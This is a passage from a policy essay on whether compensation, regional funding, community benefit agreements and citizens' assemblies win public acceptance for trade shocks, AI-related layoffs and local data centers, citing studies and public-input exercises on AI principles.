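The United States tried compensation with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which provided retraining and income support to workers whose layoffs the Labor Department traced to foreign competition. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) matched every application to the program from 1996 to 2004 with layoffs and presidential votes in 3,111 counties. Jobs lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, reduced the president's vote more than jobs lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004, this effect was smaller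 where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for aid.

That is encouraging, but the counties where more workers got aid may have differed in other ways, such as stronger unions to file the applications. An AI version would also be harder to run, because officials would have to decide whether AI caused a layoff when the employer may also have overhired or lost customers. The trade program never covered automation, and it stopped certifying new workers in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed.

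The European Union has a similar fund for mass layoffs, which it extended in 2021 to cover layoffs caused by automation. Before that, the fund had only a very small effect on far-right voting in the areas that lost jobs, according to the London School of Economics' blog (LSE, 2023).

In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019), the political scientist Jane Gingrich compared how workers in automatable jobs voted under more and less generous welfare states. Generous spending protected these workers' living standards, but it raised support for the far right as well as the mainstream left. One would expect this if voters were angry about lost status as well as lost income.

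Other evidence gives the hypothesis more support. Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, an early draft covering 187 elections in 17 Western European countries, found that populist parties did worse where governments spent more on social support. In its survey data, spending an extra 1% of GDP on unemployment benefits and job programs was associated with a drop in the chance of voting populist from 10% to about 5%. That figure probably overstates the effect, and Foster and Frieden say their data can't establish cause. Countries with big welfare states differ from others in many ways.

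Cutting support may matter more than adding it. Baccini and Sattler (2020) compared how votes changed in places with and without austerity, and found that austerity raised populist support in economically vulnerable regions but had little effect elsewhere. Gingrich also found that welfare cuts helped right-wing populists. If so, a government that sets up an AI adjustment fund and lets it lapse after five years could be worse off than one that never set one up.

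### Money for struggling regions

The best evidence on paying places rather than people comes from the EU's regional funds. Regions with GDP per person below 75% of the EU average qualify for far more money, and in 2014–2020 they received an average of €1,351 per resident, compared with €299 for other regions. A regression discontinuity design compares regions just either side of this threshold. A region at 74% is hardly poorer than one at 76%, so if their politics diverge, the money is a plausible reason.

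*Paying Off Populism* (Gold and Lehr, 2025) found that EU regional funding lowered the far-right vote in European Parliament elections by about 2.8 percentage points, up to a fifth of the far right's support. Some regions lost their funding because poorer countries joined the EU in 2004 and pulled down the average, which made these regions look richer without having become richer. A check using these regions also showed that funding lowered the far-right vote, as did another method. Funding didn't change the far-left vote, but it raised trust in democratic institutions.

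Studies of single countries are less consistent. In *Populist Voting*, Albanese, Barone and de Blasio compared Italian towns on either side of the border between well-funded and less-funded regions, and found that the extra money cut the populist vote in 2013 by about 9% of its average level. Gold and Lehr also describe a study that compared Wales with South West England and found that the money had no overall effect on the Brexit vote. It reduced hostility to the EU only where it had improved the local job market.

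*A False Promise for the Left Behind* (Lang and Lattmann, 2026) may explain the inconsistency. It used the same 75% threshold with EU-wide surveys from 1990 to 2019. The funding raised support for the EU by about 7 points on average, by 14 to 16 points among managers and by 16 to 22 among business owners. The effect was only 2 or 3 points among people outside the workforce and 1 to 7 among unskilled factory workers, and both results could be due to chance. However, the data can't show that the effect on unskilled factory workers really differed from the effect on managers.

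Lang and Lattmann's explanation is that companies apply for the money and managers handle it, so other people don't notice that they benefit. Something similar could happen with a data center. The landowner who sells the site and the contractor who helps build it know what they gained, but a retired tenant may not connect the data center with their school district's healthier budget.

### What companies and governments have offered

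AI companies began making national promises in early 2026, after they had started losing projects to local opposition. In January, Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) set out five commitments. The company would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of its electricity, put back more water than it withdraws, train local workers, add to the local tax base, and pay for AI training and local nonprofits. GeekWire reported that Microsoft also said it would turn down local property tax breaks. Microsoft is paying for more than $25 million of water and sewer work near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia. Microsoft's document acknowledges that its plans "will evolve", which gives counties little assurance that the commitments will last.

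On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The White House presented it as a guarantee that new data centers wouldn't raise household bills (*President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). According to TechInformed, the companies agreed to build, bring or buy new power generation, to pay for the power lines that serve their data centers, and to negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the electricity. The last promise matters most because it protects other customers if a data center never opens.

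President Trump had called the pledge mandatory, but Inside Climate News reports that it is voluntary. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026), by the law firm Perkins Coie, likewise describes it as a commitment by the industry itself in place of new legal mandates. Families can't sue a company for breaking the pledge if their bills go up.

A promise about electricity becomes binding when a state commission writes it into the utility's rates. Ohio's commission set binding terms in July 2025, before the pledge existed. New data centers above 25 megawatts that connect to AEP Ohio, the state's largest data center utility, must pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Microsoft is supporting a similar rate for very large customers in Wisconsin.

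The pledge says nothing about local taxes, and Oracle had already signed it when its tax break came up in Saline Township.

Local terms can go into a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or improvements to the people around a project. A township can enforce a specific promise, such as "The company will pay the fire department $500,000 by June 1," but mostly can't enforce a vague one, such as "The company will make every effort to hire locally." Saline's $14 million was part of a lawsuit settlement, which makes it more secure than a pledge, but the township negotiated it while facing the lawsuit.

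Britain has approached this through national policy. Its AI Growth Zones are areas where the government speeds up planning and grid connections for data centers. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, and others followed in North East England, Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Ministers promised £5 million per zone for skills and local use of AI, and cheaper electricity for data centers in places with spare power. In Lanarkshire they also advertised a community fund of up to £543 million over 15 years. The fund would be large for the area, but it depends on the data centers going ahead.

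The electricity discount goes to the data center, whereas households in Britain within 500 meters of new pylons are due to get up to £250 a year off their bills for ten years. Families can see that benefit on their bills, while most people in the EU's regional programs seem to have had no such visible benefit.

### Do the offers change minds?

In surveys they do, up to a point. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) told 1,010 registered voters in May about the grid upgrades, community funds and jobs that data center companies bring. The share who became more supportive was 28 points larger than the share who became less supportive. The wording was favorable, and respondents did not get the opposing arguments they would hear at a real hearing.

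Two thirds of the same voters wanted to require community benefits agreements before construction starts. Sixty-one percent wanted Congress to make the Ratepayer Protection Pledge law, and only 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough. Just 9% had heard about the signing, so the pledge is unlikely to have won over many people, and opposition to local data centers kept rising afterward.

In its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked 2,642 people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be for them to accept it. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only more than $1 million. In households earning over $150,000, the median was $50,000.

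Paying $10,000 to everyone in a township of 3,000 people, about the size of Saline, would cost $30 million. That is roughly double what Saline's settlement secured and less than 0.1% of the cost of a $43 billion project. If people meant what they said, the payment would raise support from under a fifth to nearly 60%. They may not have, since nobody had to take the money or live with the building. But the result suggests that developers have been offering much less than it would take to win consent, when they could easily afford more.

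The income pattern is more troubling. If small, poor communities accept less money, a company trying to pay as little as possible will build there. Even if each deal is voluntary, people could end up living with noise and power lines because they need the money more than others do.

Higher energy bills can weigh against offers of compensation. A poll that E&E News describes found that support for a local data center halved if monthly energy bills went up by $10, an increase that a $10,000 rebate would cover for 83 years. The polls on the rebate and the bill increase asked different people, which may explain some of the mismatch, but it also suggests that people don't weigh a rebate directly against a higher bill. In May, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 59% would think about energy or water prices when judging a proposal and only about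 27% about jobs or tax revenue.

Some offers don't involve money at all, like the AI safety rules that lowered opposition in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

### When money looks like a bribe

Offering money can also reduce acceptance. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste site. When asked, 50.8% said they would accept the site. When the researchers added that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Raising the sum made almost no difference.

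Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that people had been willing to accept something unpleasant out of duty to the country, and that payment made it a transaction instead. A large offer may also lead people to believe the site is more dangerous than they had thought. The village did later vote for the site when compensation was offered, though the canton's voters blocked it in 1995. So the effect appeared in a survey but may not decide an actual vote.

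The Swiss result probably applies only partly to data centers, because money can crowd out a sense of duty only where there is one, and few Americans seem to regard hosting a data center as a civic duty. The timing of the offer and what happens if the town refuses it matter more. An offer that comes with a lawsuit after a town has voted no looks like an attempt to get around the vote.

In 2010 Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste site, with the right to drop out, and 22 came forward. In 2024, 77% of voters in Ignace, a small town in northwestern Ontario, said they were willing, and the town is to receive about C$170 million over the life of the project. The organization also needed the agreement of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. South Bruce, a farming municipality in southern Ontario that was the other finalist, split 51%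 to 49%. Communities that hated the idea never volunteered or left early, so the 77% doesn't show what Ontario towns in general think of nuclear waste. The Ignace vote does show that a small town will sometimes accept something most people fear when it is paid and can refuse.

### Does a fair process persuade the losers?

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people judge a decision by how officials reached it as well as by what they got. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. Those who thought the officials had treated them fairly were more willing to accept the result and to regard the authorities as legitimate.

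In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, also from 1990, students had to meet a work target that someone else set. Some could give their opinion before the target was set, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

More recent work supports a weaker claim. People who get the outcome they want tend to call the process fair, so surveys like Tyler's can confuse the effect of a fair process with the effect of a favorable outcome. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), varied the procedure and the outcome separately in a series of experiments. Procedure had an effect, but getting the desired outcome mattered far more. They conclude that democratic governments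 can gain only a little acceptance by improving procedures.

Even that small benefit could be worthwhile for data centers, since late notice and undisclosed plans are among the most common complaints and are easy to fix. But a better hearing is unlikely to make a farmer accept a data center across the road that she never wanted.

### How a citizens' assembly fills its seats

Hearings attract people who have the time and are angry enough to attend. A citizens' assembly instead brings together a group chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and interested parties over several days, discuss the issue and make recommendations. Organizers invite people at random, then draw from the volunteers by stratified lottery so that the final group matches the population.

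Here is how 100 seats would divide for an American assembly, using the 2020 census shares for region and for urban and rural residents.

| Region | Seats | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Midwest | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| South | 38 | 29 | 9 |
| West | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The quotas matter because people don't volunteer at equal rates. Suppose the organizers invite 8,000 urban and 2,000 rural people, and 4% of the urban ones say yes but only 2% of the rural ones. That gives 320 urban and 40 rural volunteers. An ordinary draw of 100 people from this pool would give rural people about 11 seats. The stratified draw takes 20 of the 40 rural volunteers and 80 of the 320 urban ones.

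Quotas don't fix everything, because the 2% who volunteered are presumably more interested in the subject than their neighbors. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, dealt with this by setting quotas for concern about climate change as well as for age, education, region and urban or rural residence. An assembly on AI could set quotas for trust in AI.

Twenty rural members in an assembly of 100 are also a minority. That is fair when everyone has a similar stake, as in deciding whether the government should test AI models before release. But on where data centers should go, a proportional assembly could vote 80 to 20 to put them all in the countryside. For that question, the organizers could reserve half the seats for people from likely host areas, on the principle that people with more at stake deserve more say.

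### What public input on AI has changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles that guide a chatbot's behavior. Participants proposed rules on an online platform and voted on each other's, casting about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles, and it was about as capable as a model trained on the company's principles and showed less social bias.

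The sample matched the country on age, gender, income and geography, but the organizers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. That probably removed more rural people than urban ones, and the published analysis groups participants by opinion, not by type of place. In 2024 Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models.

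OpenAI did something comparable in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses, compared their views with its written rules, and revised some passages of those rules. The participants were an online sample, with far too few in any one country to show how villagers differed from city residents.

In October 2023, Meta paid for a larger exercise, a deliberative poll designed by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, answered a questionnaire, read balanced material, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and then answered again. Most came to accept chatbots that remember past conversations or act like humans, provided that users know about it. The main results compare countries, not urban and rural areas, and it is hard to trace any decision at Meta to them. In early 2024,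 Belgium's government convened 60 people, drawn by lot, for three weekends. Their recommendations on AI in Europe were advisory and led to no particular law.

Taiwan's online assembly has the best claim to have influenced policy. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of them made with AI. About 450 people, selected to mirror the population, then met online in small groups. They wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses, and a law passed that July requires both. The government was already looking for a way to act against the scams, so the assembly probably did more to speed up and shape the law than to cause it.

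None of these exercises decided whether a company should train or release a model, or where its data centers should go.

### Is consultation without power just decoration?

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and classed consultation as a form of "tokenism". By her standard, nearly every participation exercise on AI so far is tokenism, because the company or ministry picked the question and could ignore the answer. The experiment with the students makes this more worrying, because if people feel better after speaking about a decision that is already final, a company can gain some acceptance by listening and changing nothing.

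A government probably can't publicly ignore a citizens' panel for long without losing support. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this on 3,102 Belgians in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023). Political support was higher than with no panel when the government adopted the panel's recommendations, and lower when it didn't. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government watered many of them down, and in 2021 the members graded its response 3.3 out of 10.

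Defenders of assemblies reply that advice can be valuable without a veto, as the Taiwanese law and the disability principle suggest. They add that an organizer can commit in advance by publishing the question, promising a written answer to every recommendation by a set date, and saying which decisions are still open. A company unwilling to say which decisions are open is probably better off not convening an assembly.

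In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection, that even when an assembly has real power, everyone else has to defer to 100 strangers. A rural resident who distrusts AI companies has no special reason to trust people chosen by lottery, and in the Rainey Center's poll 48% thought a public vote should be the main way to decide on a local data center.

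Ireland used both an assembly and a referendum to decide whether to legalize abortion. In 2017, an assembly of 99 people chosen by lot recommended legalization, and the government put the question to a referendum the next year. Several counties had no members in the assembly, which could have provoked a rural backlash on an issue like this, but every voter had a say in the final decision. The change passed with 66% of the vote, and an exit poll put support at 71% in urban areas and 60% in rural ones.
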